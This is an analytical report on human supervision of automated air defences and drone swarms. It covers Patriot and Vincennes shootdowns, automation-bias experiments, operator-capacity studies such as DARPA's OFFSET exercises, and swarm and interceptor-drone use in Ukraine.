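Hawley concluded that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and often harder to learn. The supervisor has less to do but more indicators to watch. Skills fade because the computer does the routine work, and when something odd happens, the supervisor must first work out what is going on. The Army had treated automation as a reason to train crews less. Their training consisted largely of drills, which Hawley thought made them as brittle as the software in unexpected situations.

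By 2017 trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, and their exercises included incidents like those of 2003. But training was not substantially longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews kept making similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

American officials require "positive human control" of such systems, a phrase that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials could accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting the requirement. He argues that a supervised system with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, and he was no longer sure that any training would be adequate. The Defense Science Board's remedy of giving operators more control therefore helps only if the Army also keeps them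 in the job long enough to become experts.

### Automation bias and vigilance in experiments

Hawley blames over-reliance on the machine for much of what happened in 2003. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, by giving people a computer aid that is sometimes wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students without an aid caught 97 percent of certain events, while those with a highly reliable aid caught 59 percent of them when the aid failed to flag them. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

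Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found a smaller effect when they reviewed studies of automation bias, mostly in medicine. In the few trials whose results they could combine, wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. An aid can still improve decisions overall if its correct advice prevents more errors than its wrong advice causes.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on aircraft identification in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This supports Hawley's case for expertise, though answering a survey is very different from working in a control station during a war.

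These experiments only partly fit the Tornado case. The students had reliable instruments that contradicted the computer, while the Patriot crew had an icon, a failed IFF check and poor communications. The crew had also been taught to trust the system, but less trust would not have given them the missing information.

Vigilance is a separate problem. In a wartime study for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half-hour. Mackworth later found that he could largely prevent the decline by telling people each time whether they had been right.

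A Patriot crew does not have to spot faint signals in this way, because the computer flags the threat. Mackworth's result therefore has little bearing on the minute after an alarm. It is more relevant to the hours beforehand, when an alert supervisor would be following friendly aircraft and might notice that a Tornado was due back.

### The Vincennes

People can also misread correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that can engage targets automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

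The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had worked as designed. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. But the crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, because his equipment was still set to that location.

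Fogarty's investigators thought that stress had led crew members to unconsciously fit the data to the attack they expected. Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

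The display on the Vincennes was partly to blame. Its large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read a number on a smaller one and notice whether it was rising. But that number was correct and the crew did not take it in, whereas the Patriot crew believed a wrong icon. A rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing on the Vincennes, because a human had already approved the shot.

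This means that anyone proposing more human control has to say what the person will know and how the display will present it. It does not show that Aegis would not have fired on the airliner if it had been operating automatically, because an automatic rule might have treated any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as hostile.

### The case for automatic defence

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic air defence. In a saturation attack, the enemy fires so many missiles at once that operators have no time to approve each shot. Hawley warns that operators who trust the system too little in such an attack may hold it back until it fails. That mistake could cause far more deaths than Patriot did in 2003.

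Most of the targets are machines. Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor, whereas a ballistic missile that gets through can kill many people. This reasoning helps explain why Pentagon policy exempts some supervised local defences from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

Requiring approval from above can be risky too. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley says the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no missiles after that which Patriot needed to stop.

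One compromise is to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, whose paths look very different from those of aircraft. This is a sound limit for an advance authorisation, but the batteries involved in Lieutenant White's death already had it. The computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an interceptor launched against it homed in on his aircraft. Such a limit works best in airspace that commanders have also cleared of friendly aircraft.

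### Guns against drones

Small attack drones have made it cheaper to saturate air defenses. Armies now defend bases with automatic guns, including a land version of the Phalanx ship gun. Newer guns use cameras and artificial intelligence to find and follow a drone. Allen Control Systems, an American company, makes a machine-gun turret called Bullfrog that can aim itself. The company told Wired in 2024 that a person still approved each shot, but that the turret could operate fully autonomously if the government wanted.

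Human approval of each shot is quite practical against a single drone. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cover two kilometres, which gives an operator time to look at a camera image. If ten arrive together, the operator has an average of four seconds for each, and aiming and firing take up some of that. A crew could approve shots at single drones and switch to automatic mode for large attacks, but it would then be supervising the mode it was less used to when it was busiest.

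Mistakes are also likely because many small drones carry no IFF equipment and friendly units may be flying similar models nearby. Shooting down a friendly drone does little harm, but the bullets have to land somewhere. Near a town, limits on the gun's direction and height of fire can matter more than whether someone approves each burst. Using interceptor drones instead means fewer falling bullets, but someone still has to tell friend from enemy.

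None of this helps if the sensors miss the attacker, because the operators then have no target to make a decision about. This happened in two attacks on American soldiers. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage a Scud that killed 28 of them. The General Accounting Office traced the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. On 1 March 2026, in the war between the United States and Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigation assigned no blame.

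### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

The next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the American command for the region, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely.

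Many observers first suspected that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery had shot down the three American F-15Es. Sources close to the investigation then told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had misidentified the jets and fired on them, according to the Bosnian newspaper Avaz's *Tri američka aviona Boeing F-15E Strike Eagle oborio je kuvajtski borbeni avion*. El Balad's *من سماء الكويت إلى عمق إيران* cites a later CBS News report that also blamed a Kuwaiti fighter. One analyst quoted by Avaz thought the damage visible on video and the survival of all the crews pointed to missiles with smaller warheads than Patriot's.

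The official phrase "air defenses" could mean either a ground battery or a fighter on patrol. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* notes that other reports still blamed missiles fired from the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire without giving a cause.

If the reports about the fighter are right, a person in the loop misidentified three friendly aircraft during a drone and missile attack, and the incident resembles the Vincennes shootdown more than the Patriot ones. If a battery fired instead, investigators would need to establish which mode it was in, what its screen showed and how long the crew had to decide.

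## Experiments with one person supervising many machines

A Patriot crew supervises a single battery, but since the early 2000s researchers have tried to find out how many robots, missiles or drones one person can supervise, first in simulators and later with real machines in mock towns. Their answers range from about eight to 174. Much of the difference comes from what they asked the person to do.

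### Fan-out

According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), Olsen and Goodrich proposed fan-out in 2003 as a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to give it new instructions.

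Each machine goes through a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it needs the person for only the IT part. A person who is never idle can therefore look after this many machines:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a machine works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out (the number of machines one operator can handle) is 60/10 + 1, or 7. When the operator finishes with the seventh machine, the first needs attention again.

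But operators can't switch between machines instantly. If an operator needs 5 seconds to work out what the next machine has been doing, each visit lasts 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1, or 5.

The formula assumes that the machines are identical and work independently, that every visit takes the same time, and that requests for help never overlap. Real requests bunch together. If the 60 and 10 seconds are averages of times that vary randomly (exponentially, as in the simplest queueing models), the operator of seven machines is idle for almost a fifth of the time and has several machines waiting at other times. A machine waits about 16 seconds on average for the operator's attention. This hardly matters for a robot that has stopped in a corridor, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers nearly 800 metres in that time.

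Swarms fit the formula badly for two reasons. First, an operator can give one order to sixty machines, and adding ten more may take no extra time. Fan-out then limits how many groups a person can command, but is a poor guide to how many machines each group can contain. Second, the machines in a swarm get in one another's way, so neglect time can shrink as the swarm grows. Close coordination makes this worse. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two robots push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to move the box in a straight line.

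### Missiles and simulated aircraft

In an early experiment, Olsen and Wood had people send simulated robots to search an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought the limit would depend heavily on the task.

Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles can take a new target in flight, so someone has to decide which missile to redirect when an urgent target appears. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 Navy personnel on a two-screen simulator of this task. Each person managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, people performed significantly worse on three measures and understood the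 situation less well.

Cummings and Guerlain pointed out that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. They also proposed limiting the share of time operators are busy instead of the number of missiles. Performance started to fall when that share passed about 70 percent. This measure is more useful for comparing different jobs, because sixteen missiles that rarely need attention may be easier to manage than eight that need it constantly.

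The missiles were highly autonomous in flight, but a person chose where each one went, so they were semi-autonomous weapons. However, the simulator supplied the urgent targets, so the operators had to choose the right missile quickly but did not have to decide whether the target was military.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell then examined the waiting that the simple formula leaves out. They used a simulation in which one person supervised four independent aircraft. An aircraft might wait because the operator was getting reoriented, was helping aircraft ahead of it in the queue, or had not noticed that it needed help. Including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67 percent, which would reduce a fan-out of nine to three. Most of the reduction came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed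 help.

They also modelled management by exception, in which the system acts by itself unless the person objects. This puts the person on the loop and should remove most of the queue, but predicted capacity was still 36 percent lower than in a model without waiting. Automation reduces a supervisor's tasks, but the supervisor still has to notice when to step in.

### Steering a group as a single body

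*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on people and swarms, found that an operator's workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator commands the group instead of its members. Manual control of individual robots produced the highest workload.

Becker and colleagues tested an extreme form of group control in an online game that people played more than 11,000 times. Every robot received the same command, so a player could only move them all in the same direction. In one experiment, players used between 1 and 500 simulated robots to push a large block through a maze. The robots' total pushing force was the same regardless of their number, and players did best with about 130 robots.

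A second experiment varied what the players could see. Some saw every robot, some saw only the crowd's average position, and others saw the average position and an ellipse showing how far the crowd had spread. The players with the ellipse finished fastest, ahead of those who saw every robot. Early testers said following 100 robots was overwhelming.

Players moved a block better when the display hid the individual robots, because only the crowd's combined effect mattered. The same display would be dangerous for a swarm of weapons, because it would not show what each drone was approaching. A commander could see that the swarm had spread over a village and steer the attack well without knowing whom it would hit.

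*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a less extreme method, in which an operator marks areas of interest on a tablet and the machines divide their time among them without further instructions. Its designers took it to a field test run by the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and planned to measure later how well people could manage the swarm while doing another task.

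### DARPA's exercises with real swarms

That test was part of OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that DARPA started in 2017. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) explains that the programme was meant for small infantry units that would use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. Two groups of developers, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built competing swarms and brought them to mock towns where soldiers train for urban fighting.

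DARPA wanted 250 vehicles to launch from a cramped area. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the Raytheon team had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, 183 in all, according to Brown and Adams (2023) in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. They were small commercial models costing at most $3,900 each. Taranta and colleagues report that one user on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But the number of machines does not show how hard that person was working or how much they understood.

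The Raytheon team measured its operators' workload. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm. Their results are the best evidence so far on one person commanding a large swarm of real machines.

The operator, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset in a concrete building and could not see the swarm directly. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town with an icon for each vehicle. Before each session the team wrote a mission plan in phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also issue orders called tactics, such as one to survey a building, which sent four drones to look at its walls and a fifth to look at its roof. The commander did not have to name the drones, because a central program picked the nearest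 suitable ones, and each planned its own route.

Julie Adams, who led the study, told Oregon State University that the commander was like a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. The comparison is fair, but the commander also had a large staff who laid out the vehicles, ran the central program, watched for danger and changed batteries. The batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. If 80 drones each fly for 15 minutes, one lands for a new battery about every 11 seconds.

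The busiest session was on 16 November, when important visitors came to watch. The team put out 91 vehicles and tried to launch them all at once. The commander sent up 74 in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, and at one point issued 14 orders in about a minute. One order was meant to move almost 60 vehicles. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles to the swarm, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated.

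Adams and colleagues never had 100 physical vehicles in action during the sessions where they measured the workload of a commander working alone, despite the "100 robots" in the study's title. They deployed 140 physical vehicles on the last day, but two commanders shared them.

### How hard the commanders worked

Two people took turns as commander. They wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate overall workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue.

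Across 12 sessions, 3.1 percent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. Eight of the sessions had some overload. In the 16 November session, the share was 16 percent while visitors were watching and later fell to 5 percent.

The average of 3.1 percent is low, but it includes some quiet periods. In several sessions the commanders waited a long time for the team to restart the radio network. The average also includes four sessions in a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated vehicles because of rain. For a weapon, overload during the busiest minutes matters more than the average, because that is when the commander is most likely to be deciding on attacks.

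The measurements also had a serious gap because the team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset to measure the commanders' visual workload. Adams and colleagues instead used a fixed average from an earlier model of one person supervising one aircraft. This part of the estimate therefore could not rise when the display became crowded, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter also failed much of the time, and the microphone failed some of the time. Stress probably inflated the estimates of physical effort by raising the commanders' heart rates.

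Both commanders had helped develop the system over four years and used it for several hours a week. Their results show what two experts could do, and an infantry soldier with a few weeks of training might do much worse. Hawley found that the Army had moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient, so an army could not count on having such experts.

The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when network failures had grounded the real drones and the commander was struggling to issue orders to 30 simulated vehicles. It had little to do with the size of the swarm. The second-longest lasted three minutes and 35 seconds on the day of the visit, while the commander was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active.

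The commanders said choosing vehicles one by one was among the hardest parts of the job. In one session the central program could not reliably tell real drones from simulated ones, so the team asked a commander to pick out only the simulated ones. A mistake might have launched a real drone near the safety crew. The commander said he felt "red lined" when he had to keep choosing vehicles individually. The task resembles approving targets individually, since each choice needs a separate check and a mistake could hurt someone.

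### Robots that did not do what they were told

Adams and colleagues do not say how many robots failed in total, but their account of the final days shows that many did not take part as planned. On 16 November, 17 of the 91 vehicles did not set off in the first 35 minutes. Some may have broken down, and others may not have received an order in time.

On 17 November the team planned to use 118 physical vehicles, but network failures kept almost all of them on the ground for an hour and a half. When the team launched the swarm with 81 vehicles, some of the older drones began falling almost immediately, probably because gusts of up to 28 miles per hour had tilted them too far. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions then, and he had to restore the connection before he could order the remaining drones of that model to return.

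This was a common-cause failure, because the same wind affected every drone of one model. The commander could not have saved 71 drones one at a time, and the order to recall them depended on a connection that had also failed.

The next day, the commander sent five drones to attack a mock target that several machines had to reach at the same time, but only one took off. One commander recalled that, for a time, the team kept giving orders while the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," he said. With a 30-second delay, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would have been 300 metres from where the display showed it.

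Other drones worked properly but were blocked by their neighbours. Their satellite navigation could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team kept vehicles at least that far apart in the launch area. When dozens took off together, many could not find a clear route and hovered while they planned another, which drained their batteries. If a drone stayed stuck, the commander could order it to move a short distance and try again. A larger swarm therefore made more work for the commander, because its drones obstructed one another. Brown and Adams cite earlier research which found that adding robots first raises a group's total output while lowering the output per robot, and eventually lowers the total as well.

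Mock enemies put still more vehicles out of action. When a robot came close, they "neutralised" it by radio, and it had to stop its task until a mock medic revived it. At Fort Campbell they neutralised drones so quickly that the team added a person who walked through the launch area reviving them. The commander often could not tell whether a returning drone had finished its job or had been "killed".

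### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat loses machines and receives new ones, so the number a person supervises keeps changing. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how these changes affect the operator's mental workload. Each of the 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In every clip one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and then rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

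Changes of two or four drones had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. A swarm of a given size usually seemed as hard or harder if the previous one had been slightly larger, and as easy or easier if it had been slightly smaller. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones and rose when it shrank by eight.

The differences were modest, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. Still, the result suggests that if a commander has lost half a swarm and receives many new drones at once, performance may drop just when the commander must decide what the new drones should attack.

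Software can also help by choosing which machine the person should look at. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a program on the choices people made when watching only a few robots, then used it to direct their attention among 12 robots. Twelve volunteers, who took over robots one at a time in a video game, did significantly better with this help than without it.

In a separate test with a simulated operator, the program's pick matched that operator's ideal choice of robot 79 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to help in a game, where missing the right robot loses a few points. With armed drones, about one choice in five would send the supervisor to look at one drone while another needed attention more. The supervisor could not easily tell, because the program is most useful when there are too many drones for anyone to check its choices.

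### From giving orders to judging targets

These experiments measured how well people assigned tasks to machines and noticed changes. They seldom tested whether a person could make a lawful judgment about each target, which requires telling civilians from combatants and weighing the harm an attack might do.

The design of the OFFSET exercises avoided this problem. Printed square codes, similar to QR codes, stood in for people and objects. DARPA (2020) explains that at an earlier exercise in Mississippi, the codes marked hazards and items of interest in and around the buildings. At Fort Campbell, some represented enemies and others non-combatants. When a robot's camera read a code, software looked up its meaning in a table and put the right icon on the commander's display. This setup could not represent an enemy surrendering or a civilian who looked like an enemy.

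This was a reasonable choice for engineers who wanted to study large swarms without first solving image recognition. Adams and colleagues accept that real sensors would make more mistakes and might add to the commander's workload. They tried live video in earlier exercises, but outdoors it was not very useful because the pictures were poor, the radio network could carry few of them, and vehicles often lost contact. Robots inside buildings could send no pictures at all. A commander who wanted to examine a suspected enemy before an attack would therefore have had few usable pictures, or none.

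In the earlier example, 100 drones found 10 candidate targets a minute, and five people who spent 30 seconds examining each one could keep up only by working without pause. To keep each person busy less than 70 percent of the time, the limit that Cummings and Guerlain proposed, the unit would need eight people (5/0.7 = 7.1, rounded up).

The table shows why the slack matters. It assumes that candidates arrive at random, that judging each one takes a random amount of time, averaging 30 seconds, and that whoever is free takes the next one.

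| People judging targets | Share of time each is busy | Average wait before someone looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 18 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 2 seconds |

With eight people, each is responsible for 12 or 13 drones. A swarm of 1,000 drones would need 72 people. These ratios are far higher than in Ukraine, where a typical strike drone has its own pilot, but far lower than at Fort Campbell, where one person commanded 174 machines. Both results can be true because the Fort Campbell commander, who issued 14 orders in a minute, did not have to study a target for 30 seconds before each one.

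Eight is probably too low, since people who share a job must also talk to one another. When the two OFFSET commanders divided the town between them, one felt that this lightened his work, but the other felt busier because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. Eight people approving attacks in the same area would also have to make sure that no two of them sent drones against the same vehicle.

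Better swarm software would not necessarily reduce this number. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the American company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Software checks important actions against fixed limits, while a person sets the limits and approves actions with serious consequences. If every attack needs this approval, the number of approvals still grows with the number of attacks.

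A commander could reduce the staff by making the drones more selective. If each drone reported one candidate an hour instead of six, two people could judge them all and stay under 70 percent. The same two people could handle the original ten a minute if they spent 5 seconds on each instead of 30, but their judgment would be worse. Making the drones more selective might also worsen it, because the two people would see only candidates the software already rated highly. Automation bias would make them more likely to approve these without checking properly.

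## Drone swarms and interceptor drones in Ukraine

Since 2024, Ukrainian units have used software in combat that coordinates groups of attack drones, usually three at a time. Much larger groups under one person have appeared only in exercises and demonstrations. Ukraine also defends itself against hundreds of Russian drones a day, partly with small interceptor drones, which raise different problems of control.

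### Salvos, pilots and swarms

In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Artem Veselov concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has yet used autonomous swarms at scale. Reporters often describe Russia's mass raids as swarms. The main weapon in these raids is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design whose crew loads its route before launch, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains. Veselov calls a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes a large salvo. He writes that they would come much closer to a swarm if they exchanged information and reassigned targets after losses, but he sees no public evidence that Shaheds do this.

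In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers with 117 small drones smuggled close to their bases. This was not a swarm either. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to Burak Oktenli's essay *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war. Autopilot and machine-vision software helped the pilots, but the attack depended mainly on 18 months of planning.

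Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that live-fire trials have demonstrated swarms to some extent, but that nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for today's technology.

A Ukrainian system for cargo drones fits Tollast's term well. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry says the system doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month.

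The fan-out formula suits this job. If each drone flies alone for 15 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of manual control, one person can handle 15/3 + 1, or 6, drones, as long as the drones arrive at least 3 minutes apart. An attack unit that worked this way would keep a person in the loop for every strike, but each operator could carry out at most one strike every 3 minutes.

### What Swarmer's software does

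Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, sells software that takes over more of the attack. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes at length from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal article about the software. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. He said other units had used it with up to eight, and the company said it had tested it with 25.

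In a common attack, one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The operator sets a zone to search and gives the order to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers. The software determines which bomber attacks first and when, based on each one's distance from the target, battery level and remaining bombs, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a digest of the Journal's reporting. The bombers continue until the software detects that they have destroyed the target, unless the operator aborts the mission.

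Accounts differ on who picks the target. In the Journal's article, the operator orders the drones in advance to engage an enemy position once they spot one. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, also writes that the scout identifies the target. If so, the operator authorises the strike in advance, and the group is an autonomous weapon while it searches. But in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video.

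Alex Fink, who runs Swarmer's American business, gave investors a similar account in May 2026. According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), pilots at first took control of the drones to fire. In later missions, the operator "would paint the target on the screen", and the software decided which drone attacked which target. By his account, the drones are semi-autonomous weapons because a person selects every target. The two accounts could describe different units or missions.

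Once a person has approved every target, letting software choose which drone attacks each one usually reduces human control only slightly. The nearest drone with enough battery is often the right one. The choice matters more if the drones carry different bombs, or if one target is beside a house and the operator wants to see the result of one attack before allowing the next.

Cherevko reports that the system needs three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of nine. With three drones, that is still one person per drone. If the same crew could manage 25, each person would handle about eight drones, the ratio at which extra machines stopped helping in the early experiments with simulated robots.

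Fink told investors that units had used the company's platform in more than 100,000 combat missions. This figure is weak evidence of swarm use because, according to the company's profile, it counts missions by drones that carried its operating system, at "varying degrees of autonomy". Fink said the basic version provides encryption, messaging and video but no autonomy. He put the typical group in Ukraine at three drones at first and later eight to ten.

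Ukrainian officials are more cautious. The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* reports that Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, told the news agency AFP in the same month that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". The deputy commander-in-chief, Andrii Lebedenko, said that existing projects were growing but not large-scale. The evidence suggests that some units routinely use very small groups of drones, which is consistent with Tollast's judgment about scale.

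Pasika, a system made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, takes a simpler approach. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and sends the drones to attack them. A National Guard operator found this highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which can move too fast for drones that arrive one at a time. Because the drones are already overhead, the operator can spend some of the saved travel time looking at the target.

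### When the link fails

An operator can approve or stop an attack only while the radio link works, and both armies jam radio links. The drones in Swarmer's system depend less on the operator's link because they coordinate with one another over short distances, which Cherevko says makes them less vulnerable to interference. But the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*. An operator who notices a mistake at a random moment therefore waits an average of 30 seconds before sending the order to stop.

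If the link fails completely, the drone has to follow an instruction that someone gave it earlier. There are broadly four options:

- It returns or lands, so jamming stops the attack.
- It circles and waits for the link to come back, for as long as its battery lasts.
- It finishes an attack on a target that the operator has already selected. A person chose the target, but nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to it.
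- It searches for a target by itself, as an autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise.

Tollast thinks it is not technically hard to make drones turn back or change route when they meet jamming. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article, says that full autonomy is rare and that Ukrainian systems mostly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone over the last stretch to its target.

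A human chooses among the four options, but the enemy determines when that choice takes effect. If a commander allows drones to search for targets after losing contact, a Russian jammer can leave them searching unsupervised wherever it cuts the link, possibly over a village the commander never expected them to search. Permission to search without a link therefore needs its own limits on area and time, and the drone must be able to obey them even without satellite navigation.

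Jamming does not always force this choice. Both armies fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which carry video and commands without radio. The cable preserves the pilot's control, but each drone still needs its own pilot.

### Interceptor drones against mass raids

Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, according to an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, summarised in *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. Near the front, Russia also uses smaller attack drones, the Lancet and the Molniya. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 of these in the week to 4 November, and 1,609 loitering munitions on 30 October, an average of one every 54 seconds.

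Missiles are too scarce and expensive to use against every Russian drone, so Ukrainian units began chasing the drones with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Manufacturers then developed specialised interceptors. Mykola Beleskov describes this history in an analysis summarised in Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council*. By Ukraine's count, interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types in May 2026.

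Defending against a drone swarm takes many pilots if each interceptor needs its own. Suppose 60 attackers cross a district in an hour and each interception occupies a pilot for 10 minutes (both numbers are invented). Ten pilots could just keep up if the attackers were evenly spaced, and 15 would each be busy two-thirds of the time. If all 60 attackers arrived within ten minutes, the district would need 60 pilots, who would have nothing to do for most of the hour.

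Interceptor drones need more than pilots. Fink told investors that someone must detect the threat, pass its position and course to the interceptor team, and guide the interceptor to it. He said that experienced people in Ukraine coordinate these steps manually, and that most other countries have no such people. His company wants to sell those countries software that does this, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but it is consistent with Hawley's finding that air defence needs experts whom armies find hard to keep.

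Control is easier for interceptors than for attack drones in one important way, because a Shahed carries nobody and cannot surrender. Mistakenly shooting down a friendly drone usually costs only money, whereas letting an attacking drone through can kill people. Waiting is therefore often dangerous with an interceptor, even though it is often the safe choice with an attack drone.

The Cipher Brief's article says that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack could cause more deaths, and compares the Octopus to the operator-supervised defences that American policy permits. The article is the only source here for how the Octopus is controlled, and it gives no figures for how often the Octopus hits the wrong target.

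The worst mistake would be to hit a crewed aircraft. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters play a key role against Russia's new jet-powered drones. Interceptors may therefore share the sky with friendly pilots, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. Separate airspace and limits on automatic fire would reduce the danger here too, but a limit based on speed is less useful with jet-powered drones because they fly more like crewed aircraft than the older Shaheds do.

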